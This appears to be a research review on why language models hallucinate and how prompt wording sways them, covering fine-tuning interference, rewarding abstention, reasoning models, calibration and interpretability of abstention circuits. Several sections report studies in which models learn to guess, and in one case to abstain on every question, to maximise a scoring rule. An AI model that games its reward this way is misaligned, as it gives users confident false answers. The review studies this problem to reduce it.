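In 2024, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on facts it doesn't know starts to miss questions it used to answer correctly. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced this result and looked for its cause. They put each question to the model 20 times, with different worked examples in the prompt each time. They counted a fact as known if the model was consistently right, and as unknown if it was never right. Then they fine-tuned the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, all simple ones from Wikipedia such as the capital of a state, and tested it on known facts they had kept out of the training.

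A version of Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters reached 93% accuracy on the separate set in the first pass or two through the data, while it was learning the question format. Its accuracy then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new facts, and stopped falling once it had learned them. When the team left out the new facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. The drop therefore came from the new facts, not from fine-tuning itself. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, followed the same pattern.

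Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations:

- **Habit.** Fine-tuning rewards the model for answering every question, including those it can't answer, so it learns to guess.
- **Capacity.** The model runs out of room, and new facts push out old ones.
- **Interference.** Facts about similar names share parts of the network, so a change to one disturbs the others.

To separate these explanations, the researchers invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some names combined parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely, but a million places with realistic names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while a million with random identifiers lowered it by at most 4. If limited capacity were the only cause, both kinds should have lowered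 accuracy by similar amounts.

The team also made names that were part real and part identifier, and measured how similar the model's internal representation of each kind was to that of real cities before training. The four kinds scored 0.45, 0.58, 0.64 and 0.71, where 1 means identical. Accuracy fell more for kinds with higher similarity, by 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points respectively after training on 10,000 places of each kind.

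A simple model of memory explains why overlap matters. Suppose the network stores each fact as a link between a vector k for the subject (its key) and a vector u for the answer. One training step on a new fact, with subject j and answer a, changes the score of any answer y for an older subject h by

η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨k_j, k_h⟩,

where η is the learning rate, ū is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets denote the dot product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, because the keys for Bergadena and Milan are similar. The model forgets where Milan is when "Greece" overtakes "Italy". Kaplan and colleagues describe this account as qualitative, since it predicts which facts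 will suffer most but not by how much.

The experiment is less informative about whether models learn a habit of guessing. It counts only errors on facts the model knew beforehand, whereas such a habit would mostly cause errors on questions the model could never answer. Random identifiers also look so unlike place names that a habit of guessing about them might not carry over to real cities. Interference probably causes the forgetting, but fine-tuning on unknown facts could also teach a model to guess.

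There are two remedies. One is to update only the network's attention layers, which move information between tokens, and freeze everything else. The other, self-distillation, adds a second term to the training loss:

L = L_task + λ · L_distill.

L_distill measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from those of a frozen copy, which the team saved after one pass through the known facts. It resembles the penalty in RLHF for drifting too far from the SFT model. The table gives the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

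| Training | Accuracy on new facts | Accuracy on known facts kept out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation | within 1.5 points of standard SFT | about 91% |
| Standard SFT, known facts only | not applicable | 95.8% |

Freezing works by preventing the model from learning the new facts, so it suits a developer who only wants to teach a format or a style. With self-distillation, the model learns most of the new facts and retains most of those it already knew. Limiting changes to the network's weights instead of its output probabilities left accuracy on known facts at 78% to 84%.

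Developers seldom fine-tune on lists of bare facts, so the team also trained on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. Standard SFT raised the share of answers that an LLM judge preferred from 38.8% to 50.5%, but lowered accuracy on known facts from 82.0% to 79.5%. Self-distillation raised both, to 52.3% and 85.2%. Ordinary instruction tuning therefore did much less damage than training on the list of facts. A company that fine-tunes a small model on its product catalogue is closer to the worst case, because it adds thousands of new names that resemble one another and those of older products.

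### Rewarding "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues argued that models guess because tests and rewards give no credit for abstaining, but they did not train a model under different scoring. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) did so in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*. They used reinforcement learning to train two small models, IBM's Granite 3.3 (2 billion parameters) and Qwen 3 (4 billion), on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as a fifth option. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1 point, and an abstention earned r points, where r varied between experiments.

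As with test penalties, an answer with probability c of being right earns 2c − 1 points on average, so answering beats abstaining when c is above (1 + r)/2. For each reward, the table gives this threshold and the outcomes per 100 questions, rounded.

| Reward r for abstaining | Answering pays above | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 45 / 49 / 7 | 65 / 27 / 7 |
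| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

At r = −0.5, the threshold equals the chance of guessing right among four options, so abstaining never scores better than guessing, and both models stopped abstaining. At r = 0.3, Granite abstained on every question and scored 0.3 points per question. Its more selective behaviour at r = 0 would have scored only about 0.32 under the same reward, so Granite was still following the incentive closely. The scoring rule caused the guessing, at least in these two models.

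Rewarding abstention can also reduce the number of right answers. With a reward of 0.3, Qwen gave 17 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than before training, but also 17 fewer right ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, this is no improvement. If it does three times as much harm, the score per 100 questions (right answers minus three times the wrong ones) rises from −17 to 17. Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate rewards, from about −0.25 to 0.3, consistently reduce errors without a severe loss of accuracy. The figures for Qwen support this only at the top of the range. At −0.25 it gave more wrong answers than before training, and at 0 it gave ten fewer right answers with almost no reduction in errors. The test set had only about 100 questions, so each percentage is uncertain by up to 10 points either way, and the small differences may be due to chance.

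The method failed at first on open-ended mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only the responses that a model produces, and Granite abstained on only 0.03% of these problems before training, so it almost never received the reward for abstaining. The team therefore added an SFT stage that taught Granite to abstain. In one version they replaced a random 30% of the example answers with "I don't know", and in another they replaced only the answers to questions that Granite had answered wrongly.

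| Training of Granite on mathematics | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 54% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 66% | 34% | 0% |
| SFT with random abstentions, then reinforcement learning | 35% | 26% | 39% |
| SFT with abstentions on missed questions, then reinforcement learning | 21% | 34% | 44% |

The random version did better than the version that used Granite's own mistakes. Jha and colleagues attribute this to how often Granite abstained. After SFT based on its own mistakes, about 60% of its responses were abstentions, and it never recovered. They also point out that the random version made half as many errors as the original model, with accuracy only about 10 points lower. But plain reinforcement learning is the fairer comparison. The random version gave 31 fewer right answers than that model and 8 fewer wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if an error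 does about four times as much harm as a right answer does good. At that penalty, a program that always abstained would beat both, so Granite had learned to abstain more often but not which questions to abstain on.

### Whether reasoning training raises hallucination

OpenAI released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini in April 2025 and reported in their system card that they hallucinated more than the older o1. The difference was clearest on PersonQA, OpenAI's own set of questions about people. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted that the company does not appear to have published further details of that test.

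| Model | PersonQA: accuracy | PersonQA: hallucination rate | SimpleQA: accuracy | SimpleQA: hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 47% | 44% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 49% | 51% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 20% | 79% |

OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, so it makes more accurate claims and more false ones. The PersonQA figures fit this explanation. The accuracy and hallucination rates appear to be shares of all questions. If so, o1 abstained on 37% of the questions and o3 on 8%. Per 100 questions, o3 answered 29 more than o1, giving 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones.

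This comparison is between two reasoning models, because OpenAI had also trained o1 to reason by reinforcement learning, yet many people took it as evidence that reasoning training causes hallucination. A later pair of models shows the opposite trend. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini, which OpenAI lists as the successor to o4-mini, gave about a third as many wrong answers as o4-mini and abstained on half of the questions. Reasoning models can therefore be cautious, although OpenAI has not said which training change produced the caution. PersonQA figures would help to show whether the trend has continued, but the hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has only one subsection, on cases that users had flagged.

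A better test compares reasoning models with the models they were trained from. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, did this for 12 open models and grouped them by training method. Some had SFT on long chains of reasoning followed by reinforcement learning on checkable answers, while others had only one of these stages. The table shows accuracy before and after this training for six of the models. TriviaQA is an older and easier set of factual questions than SimpleQA.

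| Training | Models compared | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | GLM-4-32B-Base and GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-Base and MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
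| SFT only | Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek's reasoning version | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
| SFT only | Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek's reasoning version | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |

All four models that went through both stages became more accurate. The models that went through only one stage mostly became less accurate, and Yao and colleagues identified two behaviors that contributed to the decline. Some models repeated one wrong line of reasoning in different words. Others reached one answer in their reasoning and then gave a different one.

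These results are inconclusive because the study measured accuracy rather than false answers. A model that repeats itself until it runs out of space gives no answer, which lowers its accuracy without adding a hallucination. Guessing more often can raise both accuracy and hallucination, as it did for o3. The comparisons also differed between models. For Qwen3-32B, one of the four models with both stages, the researchers compared the same model with reasoning switched on and off, which tests the use of reasoning rather than the training. They compared the models with one stage against their versions before training.

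Reviews of this research also disagree. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites Yao and colleagues among studies that consistently found more hallucination in reasoning models, although Yao and colleagues found higher accuracy in models trained with both SFT and reinforcement learning. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) report this finding correctly and contrast it with a 2025 study by Li and Ng, in which reinforcement learning often increased hallucination even after SFT. Hu, Gu and colleagues consider the effect of combining the two stages an open question.

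Longer reasoning does not seem to be the cause. *HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark that checks answers against a reference model of a world, varied how much two commercial models could reason before answering. GPT-5.5's hallucination rate stayed between 4.8% and 5.0% from no reasoning to the high setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 7.2% without reasoning to about 8% with it, mostly because its rate on questions about causes rose from 19.7% to 27.1% at the maximum setting. *PhantomBench* (2026) found higher hallucination rates in reasoning models than in others, but no increase when a model reasoned for longer. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, hallucinated less at the medium reasoning setting than at the low one.

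If reasoning length isn't responsible, something in the training probably is, and the reward is a plausible cause. A program that checks final answers usually scores "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so it rewards guessing, as most benchmarks do. The experiments with Granite and Qwen show that changing this reward changes how often a small model guesses. Nobody has published a similar experiment on o3 or its successors.

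### Calibration after RLHF

RLHF could damage calibration even if the reward were accurate. Suppose a pretrained model gives two possible answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, and these match their true chances of being right, so the model is calibrated. A developer then trains it with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is highest when the model always gives the first answer, so training pushes that answer's probability towards 100%, though it is still right only 60% of the time.

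The penalty for drifting from the original model limits this effect. If β is the weight of the penalty, the best compromise gives each answer a probability proportional to

p · exp(r/β),

where p is its original probability and r its average reward. With β = 0.1, the first answer ends up with about 92%. A user who samples one answer is now right 58% of the time instead of 52%, so accuracy has improved while calibration has become worse.

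The loss of calibration that OpenAI measured in GPT-4 fits this explanation, but that test covered one model and one kind of question, and the developers of newer models have rarely published both measurements. Yao and colleagues found poor calibration in reasoning models that had gone through only reinforcement learning on checkable answers or only SFT. Neither group's reasoning training used human preferences, so RLHF isn't the only kind of training that can harm calibration. The researchers also trained a small classifier to estimate from each model's internal activity whether its answer was right. The classifier became less accurate for models with one stage of reasoning training, which suggests that they had lost some information about their own uncertainty, but it became more accurate for models with both stages.

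RLHF probably makes a model's token probabilities less reliable as a measure of confidence, but the evidence that it destroys the underlying information is weak. Kalai and colleagues found that four commercial models overestimated their accuracy under an open rubric. Without the pretrained versions of those models, outsiders can't tell how much of that overconfidence came from RLHF.

### Fine-tuning on one instruction

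Many companies fine-tune a model for a single task and use one fixed instruction throughout. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, measured whether this makes the model more or less sensitive to other wordings of that instruction. The task was to rank passages by how well they answer a search query. Choi defined instruction sensitivity as

S(θ) = standard deviation of M(θ, I_k) over the instructions I₁ to I_K,

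where θ is a fixed model and M is its score under one instruction. The score runs from 0 to 1 and compares the ten passages at the top of the model's ranking with human judgements, with more weight on the highest places. There were ten test instructions, none identical to a training instruction. The models had already gone through general instruction tuning, and Choi then fine-tuned them on 10,000 pairs of queries and passages. To allow for chance in the training, Choi trained each version three times.

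| Model | S before | S after training with a short instruction | S after training with a detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |
| Gemma-2, 9 billion | 0.0086 | 0.0059 | 0.0083 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.0174 | 0.0165 | 0.0155 |

For the two smaller Qwen models, fine-tuning cut sensitivity by 54% to 71%, mainly by improving the worst results. Before training, the smallest model scored 0.20 under its worst instruction and 0.48 under its best. After training with the short instruction, it scored 0.48 and 0.54 under those same two instructions.

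The 8-billion-parameter Qwen was much less sensitive to begin with. Its sensitivity fell by 31% with the short training instruction and rose by 50% with the detailed one. Either change alone could be due to chance, but the difference between them was statistically reliable and had the same direction in all three training runs. A third instruction, also longer than the short one, gave nearly the same result as the detailed one. The pattern was weaker in Gemma and did not appear in Mistral.

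Choi doesn't attribute the difference to any one feature of the instructions, since they varied in both length and strictness. Their content may matter more than their length. Under the short instruction and both test instructions that Choi prints, the model judges whether the passage "answers the query". Under the detailed instruction, the answer must also be direct and substantial. A model that had learned this stricter standard might respond less consistently to instructions that don't specify how strict to be.

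The scoring method could also reverse the conclusion, as in the dispute over rigid grading. In a second task, Qwen3-8B judged whether products matched a search. When the model wrote out its answer, sensitivity rose after fine-tuning, from 0.012 to 0.014 with one training instruction and to 0.017 with another. When Choi compared the probabilities of the two permitted labels, sensitivity fell from 0.014 to 0.012 with the first instruction and stayed at 0.014 with the second. Average accuracy was about the same under both methods, and the model wrote a valid label more than 99% of the time, so formatting errors don't explain the difference. All of these changes are very small, at most about half a percentage point of accuracy.

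### Training on many wordings

A more direct approach is to train the model on several wordings of each task. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, compared the main ways of doing this. They started with two Llama and two Qwen models that had only been pretrained, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They trained these models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets from kinds of task not included in the training. They scored outputs from 0 to 1 by how closely the wording matched a reference answer.

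Training on several wordings usually beat training on one. With one wording per dataset, the smallest Llama scored 0.210 under its worst test wording. Training on several wordings, but using only one in each batch of examples, raised this to 0.363 and raised the smallest Qwen's score from 0.308 to 0.449. Even with the best methods, the gap between the best and worst wordings was still 40% to 57% of the models' performance. Part of this gap may come from correct answers in an unexpected form, because the score depends on matching a reference answer.

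Two methods, PPCL and CoIN, add a penalty to the training loss. PPCL penalises a model for giving different output probabilities under different wordings. CoIN pushes the model's internal representations of equivalent prompts closer together and those of different prompts further apart. Neither method reliably beat simple training on varied wordings, although CoIN had the highest average score on Qwen3-8B. Sadrieh and Štefánik found that both penalties worked as intended on the training material but did not generalise. CoIN separated prompts well when the right answer was attached, as it is in training, but hardly at all when the model was given only the prompt, as it is in use.

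How the wordings are grouped into batches also affects the results. Each training step averages the parameter adjustments computed for each example in the batch. When a batch contained all the wordings of one example, at least two wordings produced opposite adjustments for 57% to 64% of the parameters. These adjustments partly cancelled out, so this was the least effective way to combine several wordings.

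In the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, submitted in July 2026, Sadrieh tried to remove the conflict between the adjustments that different wordings produce. For each parameter, the method averages only the adjustments that go in the same direction as the majority. If three wordings produce adjustments of +3, +2 and −1, ordinary averaging gives +1.3, while the new method gives +2.5. Two variants roughly halved the variation between wordings on individual examples in the two smallest models, but did not have this advantage in the 8-billion-parameter models. Sadrieh trained the larger models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices, so size may not be the reason for the difference. Sadrieh suspects that merging adjustments works poorly on those matrices.

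The thesis also shows why average scores miss much of the problem. About 54% of the variation on individual examples came from how particular wordings interacted with particular examples, rather than from some wordings being consistently better. Choosing the best wording for a whole task can't remove that variation.

More consistent answers were not always more accurate. Sadrieh examined six examples on which the smallest Llama had been especially inconsistent. After training with one of the new variants, the model answered four of them the same way under every wording, but one of those four answers was wrong. The new methods also lowered this model's average accuracy.

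The paper and the thesis give slightly different advice on batching. Sadrieh and Štefánik found that using one wording per batch gave the most reliable gains under the worst wording, while the thesis recommends shuffling all wordings and examples together, which gave the highest average accuracy in three of the four models. Both ways of batching are easy to implement, so a developer can try each on their own task. Sadrieh recommends the new merging methods only to developers who care about consistency on individual examples and can train the whole model.

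### Training on several question formats

In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made a larger change to the prompt. They rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions in three other formats (true or false, fill in the blank, and open-ended), with three paraphrases in each format. They counted a question as solved in a format if the model got at least two of the three paraphrases right. The table shows results on questions not used in training. The last column is the second divided by the first.

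| Model and training | Solved in at least one format | Solved in all four | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B, no further training | 76.7% | 12.1% | 15.8% |
| GLM4-9B, more multiple-choice questions | 81.6% | 12.1% | 14.8% |
| GLM4-9B, 30% of questions in all formats | 90.2% | 17.8% | 19.7% |
| GLM4-9B, every question in all formats | 92.2% | 19.6% | 21.3% |
| GLM4-32B, no further training | 89.9% | 26.0% | 28.9% |
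| GLM4-32B, every question in all formats | 93.3% | 31.1% | 33.3% |

For the 30% row, the team chose the questions on which the model's accuracy varied most between formats. For the second row, they used the same number of training examples, all multiple-choice. This did not raise the share of questions solved in all four formats, so the improvement came from the variety of formats, not extra training. A test on Llama-3.1-8B gave a similar result.

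The ratio makes the models look less consistent than they are. Random guessing would get half of the true-or-false questions right, so the first column includes many lucky guesses. The formats also differ in difficulty, because a model can recognise an answer among four options that it couldn't produce itself. A fairer starting point is the set of questions that the model solved as fill-in-the-blank, the hardest format. GLM4-9B solved 49% of those in all four formats before training, and 60% after training on every question in all formats.

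The training helped much less on other material. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, accuracy on open-ended questions rose only from 23.4% to 24.6%. The method therefore suits operators who can prepare training questions from the same field as the real requests.

### Reducing both faults in models of any size

Training on several formats comes closest to reducing both prompt sensitivity and hallucination with a single change. It made answers more consistent across formats and raised accuracy in all four. But Liu and colleagues marked each answer only as right or wrong and did not count abstentions. A model can also gain accuracy by guessing instead of abstaining, as o3 did, so the results don't show whether the number of false answers fell.

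Training a model to hallucinate less could make it more sensitive to how a prompt is worded. A model that learns to abstain below 65% confidence can switch from answering to saying "I don't know" when rewording the question lowers its confidence from 66% to 64%. Jha and colleagues did not test their models on reworded questions, so their results don't show how often this would happen.

Small models are a poor guide to the size of these effects in frontier models. Among the Qwen models that Choi tested, sensitivity before fine-tuning fell by 86% as size grew from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, which left much less for the training to improve. GLM4-32B without further training was more consistent than GLM4-9B with it. But larger models are not always less sensitive. In the comparison of training methods, when both models had trained on one wording, the gap between results on the best and worst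 wordings was slightly larger for Qwen3-8B than for Qwen3-0.6B.

Some of the explanations should apply to models of any size. The threshold (1 + r)/2 depends only on the reward, so a reward that favours guessing will favour it in a frontier model too. Size does change how well a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Kaplan and colleagues' memory model of interference predicts less forgetting when the vectors have more dimensions and when the language model was more confident in the old fact. Both conditions usually hold for larger models, but the team tested no models above 8 billion parameters.

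The results apply most directly to operators who fine-tune small open models for a fixed task. Before training, they can collect a few hundred questions that the model answers correctly, write ten versions of the instruction, and test the model on both sets. Repeating the tests after training will show whether the model has forgotten facts or become more sensitive to wording.

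## Studies of the network's internal activity

A training experiment can show that a reward makes a model guess, but not what happens inside the network when it does. To study this, researchers record activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a prompt, and change them to see whether the answer changes. Most of this work uses open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters because outsiders cannot access the activations of commercial models, though Anthropic has studied one of its own.

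### Reading activations and changing them

A transformer holds a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. Each layer adds an update to each vector, and after the last layer the network turns the final token's vector into a score for each possible next token. Qwen3-4B, for example, has 36 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers. The individual numbers in a vector rarely have a clear meaning, so researchers look for directions, which are patterns across the whole vector.

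Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, found such a direction by comparing 64 pairs of questions. The model should answer one question in each pair, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, and abstain on the other, such as who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that doesn't exist. The team averaged the vectors for each kind of question and subtracted one average from the other. The result is only a correlation until someone tests it, so they added it to the vectors while the model was working:

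x′ = x + m · r,

where x is the original vector, r is the direction scaled to length 1, and m is the strength. This technique is known as steering. In the middle layers of Qwen3-4B, adding the direction made the model abstain more often and subtracting it made the model abstain less often, while random directions had no effect. The direction therefore influences abstention.

The direction isn't specific to ignorance, though, since adding it also made the model decline questions it could answer. Directions the team derived from ambiguous questions and from harmful requests had overlapping effects, so all three partly reflect a general tendency to decline. The team built the test questions by the same method as the original pairs, so the results may not carry over to ordinary requests.

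### Familiar names and false answers

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) identifies directions in a model's internal activity that respond to whether the model recognises a name. The study used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each vector of activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions, called features, often correspond to something a person can describe. The team asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. In the 2-billion-parameter model, one feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another to "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". The same two features distinguished known from unknown names in all four categories.

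Steering showed that these features affect whether the model answers. On 100 questions about unknown names, strengthening the unknown-name feature made the chat version of the model decline almost every time, and removing it from the weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly and led the model to make up an answer about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown. The effects were similar but weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B. Ferrando and colleagues had found the features in the pretrained model, so instruction tuning seems to have linked refusal to a signal that pretraining had already produced.

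In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They built an approximation of the network that was easier to interpret, with 30 million features, identified which features contributed to a response, and tested the result by changing those features in the original model.

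When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude replies that it can't find a record of him. A group of "can't answer" features produces this reply. These features are active by default in any chat, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppress the "can't answer" group, and Claude replies "Basketball". When researchers activated the known-answer features in the Batkin question, Claude named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features in the Jordan question, Claude sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

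Claude can give a false answer when it recognizes a name but doesn't know the fact requested. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy did not write. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study, it said it could not confidently name one. Several known-name and known-answer features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. Strongly suppressing these features made Claude decline to answer, so they helped cause the false answer.

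This mechanism could explain why models in Fan and colleagues' experiment hallucinated more about real but obscure items than about invented ones. It could also cause invented references, which the singleton theorem doesn't explain. But Lindsey and colleagues have causal evidence from only a handful of prompts. They gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried and published the successes. Altering the answers also took changes that were large compared with the features' normal activity, and activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make Claude decline the Jordan question. The features they found are therefore only part of the mechanism, and the study doesn't show how many hallucinations the mechanism accounts for.

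### A circuit for answering or abstaining

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (September 2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues looked for the parts of a network that determine whether it answers a question. They tested ten instruction-tuned models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the questions were unanswerable because nobody knows the answer, the supplied passage doesn't contain it, or one of the documents needed to work it out is missing.

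They measured each model's preference just before it produced its first token:

Δ = z_c − z_a,

where z_c is the score of the likeliest token that could begin an answer, and z_a is the score of the likeliest token that begins an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" or "Unclear". A positive margin favours answering. Its sign matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions. The AUROC measures this separation as the probability that a random answerable question has a higher margin than a random unanswerable one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.91 across models and datasets. However, the margin was positive on 27% of unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

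Because each component of the network adds to the final vector, the margin is approximately the sum of the components' contributions. The team gave each component a scaling factor from 0 (off) to 1 (on), and trained these factors to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then pushed all the factors towards 1 in one run and towards 0 in another. The components whose factors resisted the push make up the circuit, which contained a median of 5.2% of all components. Those that promote answering tend to come earlier in the network. Even in responses that ended in abstention, the running total of contributions favoured an answer through the first 80% of the layers, then fell sharply.

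To test for cause, Nguyen and colleagues strengthened each group of components by up to three times.

| Change to the circuit | Answerable questions declined | Unanswerable questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Strengthen components that promote answering | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| Strengthen components that promote abstaining | 41.5% | 19.7% |

Both groups clearly affect the decision. But when one kind of error fell, the other rose by about the same amount, so the change made the models more or less cautious without making them better at telling the questions apart. Granite showed the same pattern on mathematics after being rewarded for abstaining.

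Removing components gave less consistent results. Removing those that promote abstaining made models switch from abstaining to answering more often than the reverse, as expected, but so did removing those that promote answering. The team attributes this to the answer-promoting components carrying much of the information that separates the two kinds of question. Removing them lowered the AUROC by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 for the same number of random components, so they do more than promote answering.

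Nguyen and colleagues also used the circuit to test whether a model's activations indicate that a question is unanswerable even when the model answers it. They trained a small classifier to predict from the circuit's activations whether a question was answerable. The classifier was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the model's own margin. A classifier trained on the same number of random components did no better than the margin. On two datasets not used in training, the circuit classifier still beat the margin by about 7 points. The circuit therefore contains information about answerability that the model doesn't fully use.

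Most of the gain, however, came from answering more of the answerable questions, as the share that the system wrongly declined fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. The overall accuracy implies that the system still answered about 25% of the unanswerable questions, only about 5 points fewer than before. A stricter threshold would catch more of these but also decline more answerable questions. So in most cases where the models answered an unanswerable question, the experiment doesn't show that their internal activity contained a usable signal of the problem. It also leaves out wrong answers to answerable questions, which are the errors that SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience count.

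### Known facts and stronger associations

A model can also give a wrong answer when it has all the facts it needs. When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking because they have learned to associate short distances with walking, even though the car has to be there. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested such conflicts between reasoning and learned associations in July 2026. They could not examine the internal activity of the commercial models they used, so their evidence comes only from the models' answers.

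The larger of the two tests has 2,925 questions. Each question names two similar scientists and gives a description that fits both, followed by one fact that rules one of them out. The model has to choose the other. Two separate questions check whether it knows the relevant facts about each scientist. The table shows error rates when the model received only the names and when it also received profiles of both scientists. The last two columns cover the names-only version.

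| Model and setting | Errors, names only | Errors, with profiles | Errors when both facts were known | Share of errors with both facts known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 3.4% | 34.5% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 0% | 6.0% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.9% | 0.2% | 19.0% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.2% | 0% | 2.6% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.8% | 0% | 7.9% | 58% |
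| GPT-5.2, high | 10.3% | 0% | 6.2% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.5% | 0% | 2.0% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3.1% | 0% | 2.6% | 80% |

In six of the eight settings, more than half of the errors came on questions where the model gave both facts correctly when asked for them separately. Some of those correct answers could have been lucky guesses, but the near-perfect results with profiles also suggest that comparing the scientists was easy once the facts were in the prompt. More reasoning helped Claude and DeepSeek a lot, GPT-5.2 a little and Gemini not at all. Gemini helped write the questions, so its error rates may be misleadingly low.

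Hu and colleagues explain the errors with a theorem in which an association that is common in the training text outweighs the one that the prompt supports. The theorem assumes that the prompt doesn't shift the balance between the two candidates, which is close to assuming that the model ignores the decisive fact. In all eight settings, the models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, which counts against the simplest version of the theory, that models just favour the more prominent name. Claude's error rate at the low setting was 17% in those cases and 34% in the others. The researchers suggest that the association is between a scientist and a particular award, institution or field, but they did not measure how often such pairs occur in training data.

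The second test has 500 questions about everyday choices, like the car wash question, and each one states the decisive fact. Error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT-5.2, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek without reasoning. The pattern therefore appears in practical decisions as well as in questions about scientists, although both tests offer only two options and use questions designed to mislead. The tests show that models make these errors, but not that associations cause them or how often they occur in ordinary use.

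### Why rewording changes the internal state

Researchers have also used activations to study prompt sensitivity. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, treat a model as a smooth function from a hidden state h, the vector at some layer, to the log-probability of a next token y. Suppose two prompts with the same meaning produce the states h₀ and h₁. A first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve by its tangent, gives

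log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀) ≈ ∇log P(y | h₀) · (h₁ − h₀).

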